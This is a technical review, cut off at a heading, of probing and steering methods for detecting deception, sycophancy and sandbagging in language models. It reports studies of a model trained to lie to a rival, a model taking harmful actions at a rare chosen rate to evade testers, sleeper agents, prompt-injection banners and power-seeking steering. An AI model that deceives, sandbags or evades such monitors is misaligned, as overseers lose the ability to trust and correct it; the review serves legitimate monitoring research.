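Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play this game, and the model lied to the rival in every test. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The second result suggests that the model still represented the truth, although someone who saw only the first might have concluded that it had stopped.

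The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the second probe had about twice as many training examples. The true value also appears in the prompt, so the probe might be decoding a copy that the model retains. But the experiment shows that a score can be near zero even when a linear probe can decode the information perfectly.

A probe trained jointly on two datasets can do well on both even when the lies in them have nothing in common. Suppose lies shift activations only along the horizontal axis in dataset A and only along the vertical axis in dataset B. A probe trained on A would have the direction (1, 0), a probe trained on B would have the direction (0, 1), and each would perform at chance on the other dataset. A probe trained on both could use the direction (1, 1) and do well on both.

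The score from Ying and colleagues' joint probe must rise with falsehood for ordinary statements but with truth for expectation-inverted ones. A single weight on a falsehood feature can't do both. Adding a feature for the unusual prompt doesn't help, because it raises all the scores in that dataset equally. The probe must therefore use other information, which could be a general signal of violating expectations or something specific to those examples.

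Testing on a kind of lie absent from training helps to decide between these explanations, because a shared direction should still work there, while a patchwork should not. Results so far are mixed. Al Zami and colleagues' probes did fairly well on the dataset left out of training (0.850), but Anthropic's fine-tuned lie detectors did less well on new types of lies (0.70 to 0.75).

### Comparing the directions themselves

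Researchers can also study transfer by comparing the directions of two probes, usually with cosine similarity. This measure can be misleading because activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Two probes may have a low cosine similarity but still give similar scores, if they differ only along directions where activations hardly vary.

Ying and colleagues use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes this variation into account:

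similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A is the probe from the training domain and w_B is a reference probe from the test domain. Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which measures how much they vary in each direction and how their dimensions vary together. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

For example, the probes w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1) have a plain cosine of 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Suppose the test activations have covariance Σ = diag(100, 1), so their variance is 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second. The numerator is then 100 − 1 = 99 and each square root is √(100 + 1) = √101, which gives a similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. The similarity is high because nearly all the variation in both scores comes from the first dimension, where the probes have the same weight. With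 the variances swapped, it would be −99/101, so the similarity depends on the test data as well as on the probes.

Across Ying and colleagues' matrix, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. For example, the probes for definitional and empirical truth had a plain cosine close to zero, but one transferred to the other with an AUROC of 0.99.

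This weakens an earlier argument for separate kinds of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes from different tasks usually had plain cosines below 0.5, and cites this as evidence that truth directions are specific to tasks. However, the cosine explained only 35% of the variation in how much performance the probes lost, so a low cosine isn't good evidence that two probes detect different things.

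*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found a closer relationship for probes that detect hallucinations, with a correlation of 0.86 between the plain cosine and transfer. This correlation is based on only six pairs of datasets. Even if the pairs were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.98. The paper also points out that the cosine could be low because the datasets contain different types of hallucination or because they differ in format and labelling.

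### Why the Mahalanobis cosine fits so well

A mathematical relationship explains most of the close fit. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, show that both the AUROC and the similarity depend on the transferred probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the test data. This ratio, s, is the gap between the average scores of the two classes divided by the typical spread of scores within a class. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve and the classes are equally large, then

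AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the reference probe also separates the test classes very well, then

similarity ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

Both curves flatten out as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line:

| s | Similarity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

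The relationship held well in practice. R² was above 0.93 for three models, for several layers of the largest one, and for tasks unrelated to truth, such as classifying text by the author's gender. With the plain cosine, R² fell as low as 0.06. The relationship fit less well (R² of 0.79) when the reference probe was a difference of means, a method many studies in this field use. In simulations, it also fit less well (0.84) when the classes were very unequal in size.

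The high R² is little evidence about how a model represents truth, since the theory predicts it for any suitable pair of probes. Computing the Mahalanobis cosine also requires activations from the test domain and a reference probe trained on labels from that domain, so it can't be used to forecast transfer to unfamiliar behaviour. Someone who has those labels can measure the AUROC directly. The Mahalanobis cosine is more useful for explaining why a probe transfers, or for correcting claims based on the plain cosine. The June paper suggests that an unsupervised reference probe might remove the need for labels, but leaves this for future work.

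### Erasing directions one at a time

Ying and colleagues propose a truthfulness spectrum, on which truth directions range from fully general to domain-specific. Ordinary probes may mix these directions, so the researchers tried to separate them by erasing directions from the activations.

They began with a probe trained on all domains, whose direction is the unit vector v. They removed the component of each activation x along v by replacing x with x − (v·x)v, then trained a new probe on the result and repeated the process. The first direction was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and the next few also worked well across domains.

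After removing these general directions and others shared by smaller groups of domains, they trained a separate probe on each domain. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but mostly close to chance on the others. The activations therefore contain signals that distinguish true from false statements in only one dataset, even for types of truth where ordinary probes transfer almost perfectly.

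In another experiment, Ying and colleagues erased all the linear information about one type of truth and retrained the probes. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, but they transferred well to some domains and failed on others. The failures depended on which type had been erased. In a simple mathematical model of these results, most of the shared information lay in directions common to three to six domains, rather than in a single universal direction or in isolated ones.

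These experiments are strong evidence that information about the labels overlaps in complicated ways. They are weaker evidence about truth itself, because a direction that works in only one dataset may reflect a peculiarity of its wording. Gemini wrote the statements for four of the five types, and the researchers acknowledge that model-written data may contain such peculiarities. The ethical statements came from an existing dataset and have their own format. The researchers could test for these effects by having another model or a person write a second set of statements of each type. A direction specific to logical truth, unlike one that reflects a quirk of Gemini's writing, should work on both sets of logical statements.

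The researchers also steered Llama-3.1-8B along these directions as it answered factual questions, and measured how this changed the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small: a rise of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by only about 1.05. The test also favoured the specific directions, because many of them came from data about facts, while the general one mixed in sycophancy. The results suggest that a direction can help detect lies in many domains without being a good way to make a model more truthful.

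### What post-training does to the sycophancy direction

A base model has learned only to predict text, and post-training turns it into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues compared the two to see where the gap between sycophancy and other falsehoods comes from. Probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B Llama model and 0.62 in the chat version. The AUROC fell similarly in the 8B model, from 0.74 to 0.59.

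The size of the change may depend on how the researchers fitted the probes. In two pairs of Qwen models, a clear difference appeared only when they penalised large weights more heavily. They also trained separate probes for the base and chat models, which Jayabahu shows can be misleading. Across 14 versions of a prompt for a single model, newly trained probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000.

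Applying a base model's probe to its chat version can help separate a change in the model from a change in the probe. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) did this for ordinary truthfulness in Mistral-7B. On three sets of statements, the base model's probe was between 0.1 points less accurate and 4.7 points more accurate than the chat model's own probe. Truth directions seem to survive post-training fairly well. The same test with sycophantic lies would show whether post-training moves the directions for those lies.

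Ying and colleagues suggest that the separation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Later work casts doubt on that difference, at least for the kind of sycophancy Ying and colleagues tested. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of models from five families. Every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. Post-training mostly added a tendency to abandon an answer when the user objected to it. Ying and colleagues used expert biographies to test deference to a claim in the prompt, which the base models in the later study already showed.

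Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. They measure the lead a model's original answer has over the one the user suggests, and how much the suggestion reduces that lead. If a suggestion reduces the lead by 2 units, a model that started with a lead of 1 switches but a model that started with a lead of 3 doesn't, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Post-training tends to increase the lead, so a chat model can switch less often than its base model even when the user's claim influences it no less.

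In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 model lineages through training, testing 741 versions in total. They used short moral dilemmas and wrote the model's first verdict themselves rather than letting the model generate it. In most lineages, both deference and giving way to pushback appeared before post-training, which then increased or decreased them. The pushback result differs from that of Yao and colleagues, perhaps because the models in Yao's study were defending correct answers they had given themselves. In one model, giving way became more than twice as common when instruction-style data was added late in pretraining, so even a "base" model may have learned from text that resembles chat.

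Post-training determined which questions a model answered sycophantically. For Tülu-3, an 8B model, predicting these questions from the checkpoint just before the final stage removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting them from a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. Researchers who collect sycophantic replies from one chat model therefore can't assume that another model built on the same base will be sycophantic on the same questions.

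Internal evidence also suggests that post-training modifies sycophancy more than it creates it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found a usable sycophancy direction within the first 0.22% of one model's pretraining. Steering the finished chat model with this direction still made it more sycophantic, although directions from early checkpoints had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Chen and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that post-training strengthened the components that carry the user's opinion but barely changed how the model retrieves its own answer.

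Strengthening those components could by itself produce the separation that Ying and colleagues observed. Suppose a sycophantic lie shifts activations by 1 along a falsehood axis and by 1 along a perpendicular axis for following the user's opinion. The cosine between this shift and the falsehood axis is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Doubling the shift along the opinion axis lowers the cosine to 1/√5, or about 0.45, without changing how the model represents falsehood. This is one possible explanation, and nobody has tested it on Ying and colleagues' examples.

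### Restricting what the probe can use

If probes fail to transfer because they pick up dataset-specific features, removing those features from their input may help. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* tries this. A small Llama model answers questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and as honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker. The researchers average the activations for each character into one vector, then find the main directions in which these vectors differ (the principal components). They give the probe only each activation's position along the top three.

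On the full activations, the five sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between the two. The five deception datasets showed no such clusters. Using the persona coordinates instead improved transfer between the two sycophancy clusters and for most pairs of deception datasets, though it sometimes lowered scores within a dataset.

The clusters may reflect two forms of sycophancy, which would fit Baez and colleagues' results for Llama. But the persona study leaves open whether such clusters are real or a product of its method. The sycophancy test sets also have only 22 to 40 examples each. With 20 examples per class, an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.16.

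The researchers also combined the deceptive and sycophantic characters into a single set of coordinates and tested transfer across both behaviours. This improved transfer for many pairs, especially those where ordinary probes had done badly. A gain on the worst pairs does not necessarily mean that the new probe works, because replacing a reversed probe that scores 0.3 with a useless one that scores 0.5 counts as a gain of 0.2.

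The study includes two controls that help with this problem. One gives the probe a random direction, which shows how much improvement comes from discarding information. The other uses principal components of the training dataset, which shows whether the characters add anything beyond ordinary compression. The study reports the results only in charts, some for individual dataset pairs and some for averages, and doesn't state the size of the advantage over either control. It supports persona coordinates as a promising way to reduce overfitting, but doesn't establish that deception and sycophancy share an underlying persona.

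Yoo and Skapars also restricted the probe's input, but chose among the principal components of the training data. They trained probes on role-play and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging, starting with the top 100 components. One method added components one at a time, keeping whichever most improved the score on labelled examples from the target dataset. This method needed 8 to 15 components on average, and the probe's weights still came only from role-play.

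Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that doesn't use those labels, since a real monitor wouldn't have them. A language model read the role-play examples at either end of each component, described the contrast between them, and rated how likely that contrast was to help detect deception elsewhere. It gave a high rating to a contrast between denying or deflecting and providing details, and a low rating to a contrast between medical leave and project updates. They kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs.

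| Components used | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the target | 0.936 | 0.869 |

For insider trading, the components chosen by the language model closed 78% of the performance gap between the full activations and the components chosen with target labels, but for sandbagging they closed only 25%. On a third dataset, where the trader denies its earlier conduct, the full activations already scored 0.874, which left little room to improve.

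Choosing components by their weight in the role-play probe didn't help, which suggests that its most heavily weighted features were largely specific to role-play. Choosing components that separated the target classes well wasn't enough either, because weights learned from role-play could still combine them wrongly. On sandbagging, that method did worse than chance.

The row for components chosen with target labels shows that information learned from role-play can, in principle, be used to detect sandbagging in this model. Yoo and Skapars scored each choice on target examples that they hadn't used to make it, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But those examples came from the same dataset, so the probe's success could still depend on that dataset's format. A stronger test would be to choose components using one sandbagging dataset and score the probe on another with a different format.

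## Does the model use the direction that the probe reads?

A probe can transfer well to new data even if the direction it reads plays no part in producing the behaviour. To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activations along it and see whether the model behaves differently.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering adds a direction to an activation, while ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

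steering: h → h + αv

ablation: h → h − (h·v)v

Here h is the activation, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. The product h·v measures how far the activation extends along v. For example, if h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2.6. Steering with α = 2 changes h to (4.2, 2.6), which raises h·v to 4.6. Ablation changes h to (1.44, −1.08), which lowers h·v to 0. Because ablation sets h·v to 0 for every activation, a probe that reads v then gives every example the same score.

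Steering tests whether activity along the direction is enough to produce the behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Both properties affect how well a probe works as a monitor. If a model can't deceive without activity along some direction, a probe on that direction should miss little deception. The probe should raise few false alarms if activity along the direction always leads to deception.

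Real experiments support weaker conclusions than these. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, notes that another feature might compensate for an ablated one on different inputs, and that steering may bypass the computation that normally produces the feature. *Many Are My Names* (2026) adds that ablation understates a feature's role when several features carry the same behaviour, and that steering puts the model in states it wouldn't normally reach.

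Some directions pass both tests. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a direction that makes a model's replies "derail" when added. Ablating it reduced derailed replies from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of most replies but left the behaviour in place. The researchers ablated the direction at all 80 layers because later layers can restore what an ablation at a single layer removes.

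### Steering moved the model's judgement more than its behaviour

Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B at five neighbouring layers at once. They used three of their directions for each target: difference of means with averaging, logistic regression with averaging, and the attention probe. A steering strength of 1 moved the average activation without the behaviour to the same point along the direction as the average activation with it.

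Their main measure, the normalised indirect effect (NIE), concerns how the model judges a transcript. The model reads a conversation without the behaviour and answers a question such as whether the assistant was deceptive. Let D be the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". Then

NIE = (D for steered negatives − D for negatives) / (D for positives − D for negatives)

Suppose D averages −0.6 for honest transcripts and 0.2 for deceptive ones, and steering raises the honest average to −0.2. The NIE is then 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so steering moved the model's judgement halfway from the honest average to the deceptive one. Steering changes only the transcript's activations, not the question's.

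To measure behaviour, Bajwa and Poesio removed the last reply from a conversation and had the steered model write a new one. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the new reply from 1 to 10 for the target behaviour. The table shows results on new data at a steering strength of 2, the highest they tried. The last column gives the average behaviour score before and after steering with the difference of means.

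| Test set | NIE, difference of means | NIE, attention probe | NIE, logistic regression | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liar (deception) | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 2.12 → 2.92 |
| Roleplaying (deception) | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 6.71 → 6.71 |
| Anthropic-HH (high-stakes) | 1.34 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.67 → 2.38 |
| Arithmetic (sycophancy) | 0.40 | 0.77 | about 0 | 1.04 → 1.00 |

Difference of means steered the model's judgement best for deception and high-stakes awareness, and the attention probe steered it best for sycophancy. Logistic regression had the weakest steering effect on every dataset, although it was the best detector on Roleplaying and Anthropic-HH. On AI Liar, the logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.974, but adding its direction made the model slightly less likely to call an honest transcript deceptive.

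The example of truth and formality shows how a direction can be good for detection but poor for steering. The activation was (t + f, f), where t is truth and f is formality, and logistic regression found the direction (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the activation raises t by 2 but also lowers f by 1. Adding (2, 0), which lies along the difference of means, raises t by 2 and leaves f unchanged.

Steering mostly left the model's own behaviour unchanged. On Anthropic-HH, it moved the model's judgement further than real high-stakes conversations did, but the behaviour score rose by only 0.7 points and the replies became much less coherent. A direction like this may represent high stakes without controlling how the model responds to them. Similarly, a direction that changes whether a model recognises deception in a transcript may not affect whether the model itself deceives.

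There were two clear exceptions. On messages similar to the high-stakes training data, the behaviour score rose from 4.08 to 7.54 at a strength of 2 and fell to 2.46 at −2. On arithmetic, steering with the difference of means at a strength of 1 raised the sycophancy score from 1.04 to 9.42. Yet the NIE at that strength was −0.92, so the model became less likely to call a transcript sycophantic. Coherence also fell by about half, and at a strength of 2 the replies were incoherent and no longer scored as sycophantic.

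Small changes in the behaviour scores mean little, because each score averages only 24 replies. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two independent averages would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points. Bajwa and Poesio also didn't check the judge's scores against human ratings.

NIE values are hard to compare between behaviours because the denominator differs. On the familiar high-stakes messages, the NIE ranged from −4.30 to 1.57. D lies between −1 and 1, so the denominator was at most 2/5.87, or about 0.34. The unsteered model must have given fairly similar answers for high- and low-stakes messages, which made the effect of steering look large. Comparisons between directions on the same test set avoid this problem.

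### Is sycophancy the exception, or is it the data?

Bajwa and Poesio suspect that the attention probe steered best because of the format of their sycophancy data rather than sycophancy itself. Averaging dilutes the final word, where the replies differ, which weakens the two averaged directions for both steering and detection. The attention probe gives that word more weight.

The difference of means at the last token detected sycophancy best and also avoids this dilution, but it was never used for steering. If it steered better than the attention probe, sycophancy would fit the same pattern as the other two targets. Testing longer replies that defer to the user throughout would also help.

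The exception is somewhat more convincing because the researchers picked the layers where the difference of means had the largest effect on the model's judgement, which should have favoured that method. They used layers 11 to 15 for deception and layers 6 to 10 for sycophancy and high stakes. For the latter two, the best layers for detection came about ten layers later, so a researcher who steers at the layer where a probe works best could easily miss an effect.

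### Directions that steer but fail under ablation

All of these steering experiments started from examples without the behaviour, so they couldn't show whether removing a direction would suppress it. In 2026, an independent researcher tested this for sycophancy and refusal, using the same directions for detection, steering and ablation.

Detection usually worked well, with AUROCs of at least 0.91 on held-out data, and the researcher reports that every direction could steer. Ablation gave much less consistent results:

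| Model and behaviour | Ablating the difference of means | Ablating the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced the behaviour | Reduced the behaviour |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised it by 3 percentage points | Reduced the behaviour |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced the behaviour | No clear effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed (AUROC only 0.49) | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

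The researcher blames confounds for the failures of the difference of means. In the earlier example, where length was a confound, the difference of means was (1, 3), and only the first coordinate came from falsehood. If a new false statement isn't unusually long, its shift is (1, 0). Ablating the difference-of-means direction then leaves (0.9, −0.3), which keeps 90% of the shift in the first coordinate.

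However, this explanation works only if the confound differs between the training and test prompts. If it is equally strong in both, the shift is (1, 3) and ablation removes all of it. In general, ablating the exact difference of means makes the two class averages identical in every direction, at least at the layer and tokens used to compute it. Measuring the confound directly in the prompts used for ablation would strengthen the researcher's account.

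As a remedy, the researcher proposes a limited form of whitening, which reduces the influence of directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. The method removes the single direction of greatest variation within the classes and then recomputes the difference of means. In Gemma-2, the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of 0.54, and ablating the new one lowered refusal by 17 percentage points. In Mistral, the cosine similarity was only 0.12, which suggests that the original direction was almost entirely a confound.

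Whitening does not always improve the direction. If examples vary most in how strongly they show the behaviour, whitening removes part of the signal. It made the refusal direction in Llama-3 slightly worse and left the sycophancy direction unchanged.

The researcher turned this into a procedure that uses the original direction if the cosine is at least 0.80 and the whitened one otherwise, then ablates it and checks that the change in behaviour is statistically significant. Across 22 cases, it found a working direction in all 17 where one existed and flagged the other five. But the researcher chose the threshold using the same cases, so this isn't an independent test. The researcher also worked alone and studied only four model families and two behaviours, neither of which is deception or power-seeking.

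The tilt of the logistic regression direction might explain why ablating that direction failed on sycophancy in Llama-3, where ablating the difference of means worked. A confound in the difference of means can't explain this result. In the formality example, ablating (1, 0) turns (t + f, f) into (0, f), which removes truth. Ablating the logistic regression direction instead gives (t/2 + f, t/2 + f), so a later layer that reads the horizontal axis would still receive half of the truth signal.

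*Centered Ablation* (2026) reports a similar mismatch at the last layer, where the direction that best separated the classes was the least effective one to ablate.

### What a failed ablation can miss

A model can keep the same information in several directions, so it may not need the one that a researcher removes. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. A model stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can recover y perfectly from the second copy. If the model uses only the second copy, its behaviour won't change, even though that behaviour depends completely on y.

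Jiang found this in small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. After ablation, a newly trained probe was about as accurate as before in 58 of 60 cases. On two of the tasks, ablating one direction reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%, which might suggest that they hardly used the information.

Jiang then removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe could beat chance or the number of removed directions reached a limit. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, the average loss was now 78–98% of the accuracy above chance. Removing the same number of random directions caused a loss of less than 4%, so the damage wasn't simply due to the size of the intervention.

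Ablating a single direction can therefore show that a model relies on it, but a null result doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information. Ablation could have failed in the refusal and sycophancy study because the model had other copies of the information. The researcher didn't report training new probes after ablation, which could have tested for this. Later layers could also have restored the signal, a limitation the researcher acknowledges. Ablating at every layer makes restoration less likely, but the model may still have other copies.

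Removing many directions doesn't always remove the information. In pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, Jiang's procedure reduced probe accuracy to chance in only 4 of 16 cases before reaching its limit of 256 directions. Non-linear copies of the information may also survive. Nobody knows how many directions a model with billions of parameters uses for something like sycophancy, or how many a researcher could remove before damaging the model's general performance.

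Jiang also found that the best layer for reading a variable was later than the layer where ablation did the most harm. In a 160-million-parameter model that tracked the depth of nested brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11. Ablation did the most damage at layer 7, where it lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points. Bajwa and Poesio's best layer for detection was likewise later than their best layer for steering.

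Finally, an ablation test has to measure the model's behaviour, because a drop in a classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the direction. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, removing three directions lowered a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8%. The drop disappeared when the researchers computed the directions on one part of the data and tested them on another. Steering along these directions didn't reliably change the model's behaviour either.

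### Why some traits steer better than others

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared 36 traits in Llama-2-7B-Chat, including power-seeking inclination, survival instinct and willingness to accept new goals. For each trait, Braun used 250 pairs of answers to a question, one showing the trait and one not, and computed the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets of answers. Braun then added this difference to the model's activations while it answered 500 new questions, and measured the change in the log-odds of the answer that shows the trait.

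On average, steering worked, but about a third of answers moved the wrong way. The share was 3% for one trait and 50% for another. For the six most steerable traits, the log-odds rose by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, depending on the type of training prompt, which multiplies the odds by about 8 to 23. For the six least steerable traits, about half the answers moved the wrong way.

Two geometric properties predicted how well a trait could be steered. One is how closely the differences from individual pairs align with their average. If two pairs give the differences (1, 3) and (1, −3), the vertical parts cancel and the average is (1, 0). Each difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with that average and is more than three times as long. In Braun's data, individual differences were typically about twice as long as their average for the most steerable traits and more than four times as long for the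 least steerable.

The other property is how well the two kinds of answer separate along the difference of means, measured by the same signal-to-noise ratio that determines a probe's AUROC. So when a difference-of-means probe detects a trait well, its direction also tends to be able to steer that trait.

Logistic regression separated the answers almost perfectly even for the least steerable traits, but this is weak evidence about the model. Braun fitted and tested these directions on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 numbers. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, even if the labels are random.

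*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that some traits, such as accepting a neutral change of goals, were highly steerable, while many others were practically impossible to steer. It also found that steering often favoured a particular answer letter, such as B, even when each letter appeared equally often in the data. Some apparent control over a trait may therefore be control over the choice of letter.

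Better prompts didn't remove the differences between traits. Braun tried seven formats for the training examples, some with instructions or worked examples. The directions they produced for the same trait had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet steering tended to work well or badly for the same traits whichever format Braun used. Braun concludes that a single direction approximates some traits poorly. But each trait has only one set of questions, so inconsistent questions could produce the same result as an inconsistent representation.

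Even reliable steering on the power-seeking questions would be limited evidence that the model uses this direction when it acts to gain power. The questions are about whether the model wants influence or authority, so steering changes its answers about what it wants. An agent might collect unnecessary permissions without any change along this direction.

### Does a monitor need a causal direction?

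A probe could detect deception from a by-product of it, just as a smoke alarm detects fires from the smoke they usually produce. Such a probe would fail both causal tests but could still be useful. To flag deceptive replies from a fixed model in familiar conditions, a probe mainly needs good results on representative data.

The link between the by-product and the behaviour can break when conditions change. Suppose a probe reads a feature that occurs in 95% of deceptive replies and 5% of honest ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. If further training makes the feature equally common in both, the AUROC falls to 0.5, even if the model deceives as before. The researcher who tested refusal and sycophancy reports that fine-tuning can also separate detection from control. This change can't be detected from the probe's old test scores.

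A direction that passes a causal test may still make a poor monitor. Steering along Buchan's direction also reduced agreement with true statements, so a probe on it would flag honest replies. An intervention may even work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Jiang cites earlier work in which changing a set of directions altered a model's output in this way.

Some signals are worth reading even if they cause nothing, because they are part of what makes a reply deceptive. Al Zami and colleagues' knowledge direction is an example. Knowing an answer doesn't cause a model to deny knowing it, but whether the denial is a lie depends on whether the model knows the answer. This remains true even if a change in the model's training or prompts makes the probe worse at reading that knowledge.

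## Which checks suit a probe for each behaviour?

Activations carry information about the words of a text as well as the model's behaviour, so every probe needs a text-only baseline. A word-counting classifier trained on the same examples shows whether vocabulary alone can predict the labels. Comparing the probe with a strong language model that reads the transcript shows whether the probe adds anything to a monitor that operators could use instead.

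In 2026, another independent researcher ran the word-counting check on a probe meant to detect the calculations a model uses to take an action at a chosen low rate. A model could hide a harmful action from testers this way, for example by taking it only once in a thousand opportunities. The probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out transcripts, but a classifier that only counted words in the prompts scored 0.90, above the 0.75 limit the researcher had set in advance for an acceptable dataset. The classifier's most useful words included "hex" and "ascii", which the researcher had put in the prompts to keep the model on topic.

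The probe scored only 0.83 on the email tasks. The word counter's 0.90 also covers coding tasks, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but even the probe's overall gain of 0.04 over the word counter is weak evidence that it detects more than vocabulary. The researcher also looked at the probe's score for each token. High scores mostly fell on the intended calculations, but one harmless transcript had a peak at "Let's pick Thursday at 10 AM".

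Probes can also rely on shortcuts other than words, such as a page's appearance. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* studies prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an agent reads. A linear probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separated clean web pages from pages containing a malicious banner, with an AUROC of 0.998. A similar-looking banner of scrambled text could give the same score against clean pages, and the probe couldn't reliably tell the two banners apart. For attacks in the page's text or in tool output, four metadata values were enough to separate the classes. The activations may still contain information about what the banner meant, but the 0.998 isn't evidence that they do. A baseline should therefore include format, length and appearance where these could reveal the label.

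Some probes clearly beat a word counter. McKenzie and colleagues trained a word counter on the same synthetic conversations as their high-stakes probe, and it did much worse than the probe on the outside datasets. Vocabulary therefore can't explain most of the probe's performance.

### Does the probe add anything to a text monitor?

Hollinsworth and colleagues note in *Telling FIBS* that comparisons between probes and language models that read the text have given mixed results. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared the two approaches on a version of GPT-4o, using tasks that included detecting violent content and wrong answers. Asking the model directly was a reasonable baseline, but probes did substantially better with enough labelled examples. They recommend combining the approaches where computing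 power allows, by asking the model the question and probing its activations just before it answers.

Access to activations isn't always an advantage. Cooney tested two versions of the unrelated-questions detector, and the one that used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" had a higher median balanced accuracy (0.81) than the one that used activations (0.76). But Hollinsworth and colleagues cite Parrack and colleagues (2025) as evidence that activations help when a model's output looks safe but its internal state reveals strategic deception.

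For an operator who already has a text monitor, the useful measure of a probe is how much adding it improves detection. Suppose a text monitor and a probe each catch 60 of 100 lies. The probe adds nothing if both catch the same 60, but if their errors are independent, together they catch 84, because both miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the lies. Combining them also adds false alarms, so a fair test resets the thresholds to keep the combined false positive rate equal to the text monitor's original rate. McKenzie and colleagues found that many combinations of a probe and a language-model monitor did better than either alone, which suggests that the two detect partly different things.

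### What random controls can rule out

Another common control is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes sorted the evidence available to a model into three classes with an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.91, depending on the model. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 0.33, which is chance for three classes. Similarly, probes for leaks of confidential prompts in *The Model's Tell* (2026) had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.52 after shuffling.

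Shuffling the labels breaks their link to every feature, including confounds, so a probe that relies on a confound also loses accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this drop the probe's "selectivity" and is too generous in treating a large drop as a sign that the activations encode the target property. The banner probe would pass this test, because its accuracy would fall from 0.998 to about 0.5. Shuffling is still worth doing, since a high score with shuffled labels would reveal a fault such as the same examples appearing in both the training and test sets.

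Another control is to score random directions. Their average score is uninformative because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, so the average over many random directions is 0.5 on any dataset. The spread of scores is more useful. In the sleeper-agent study, the best random direction did almost as well as the probe. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports random scores tightly grouped around 0.5, compared with at least 0.7 for its trained probe. This makes it unlikely that the probe succeeded by luck, but it could still be detecting format.

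*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also trains probes on activations randomly compressed to 64 numbers. These probes can score well because the compressed activations keep some of the original information, so their scores show how well probes work after compression, not how well they would do by chance.

### How many alarms are false?

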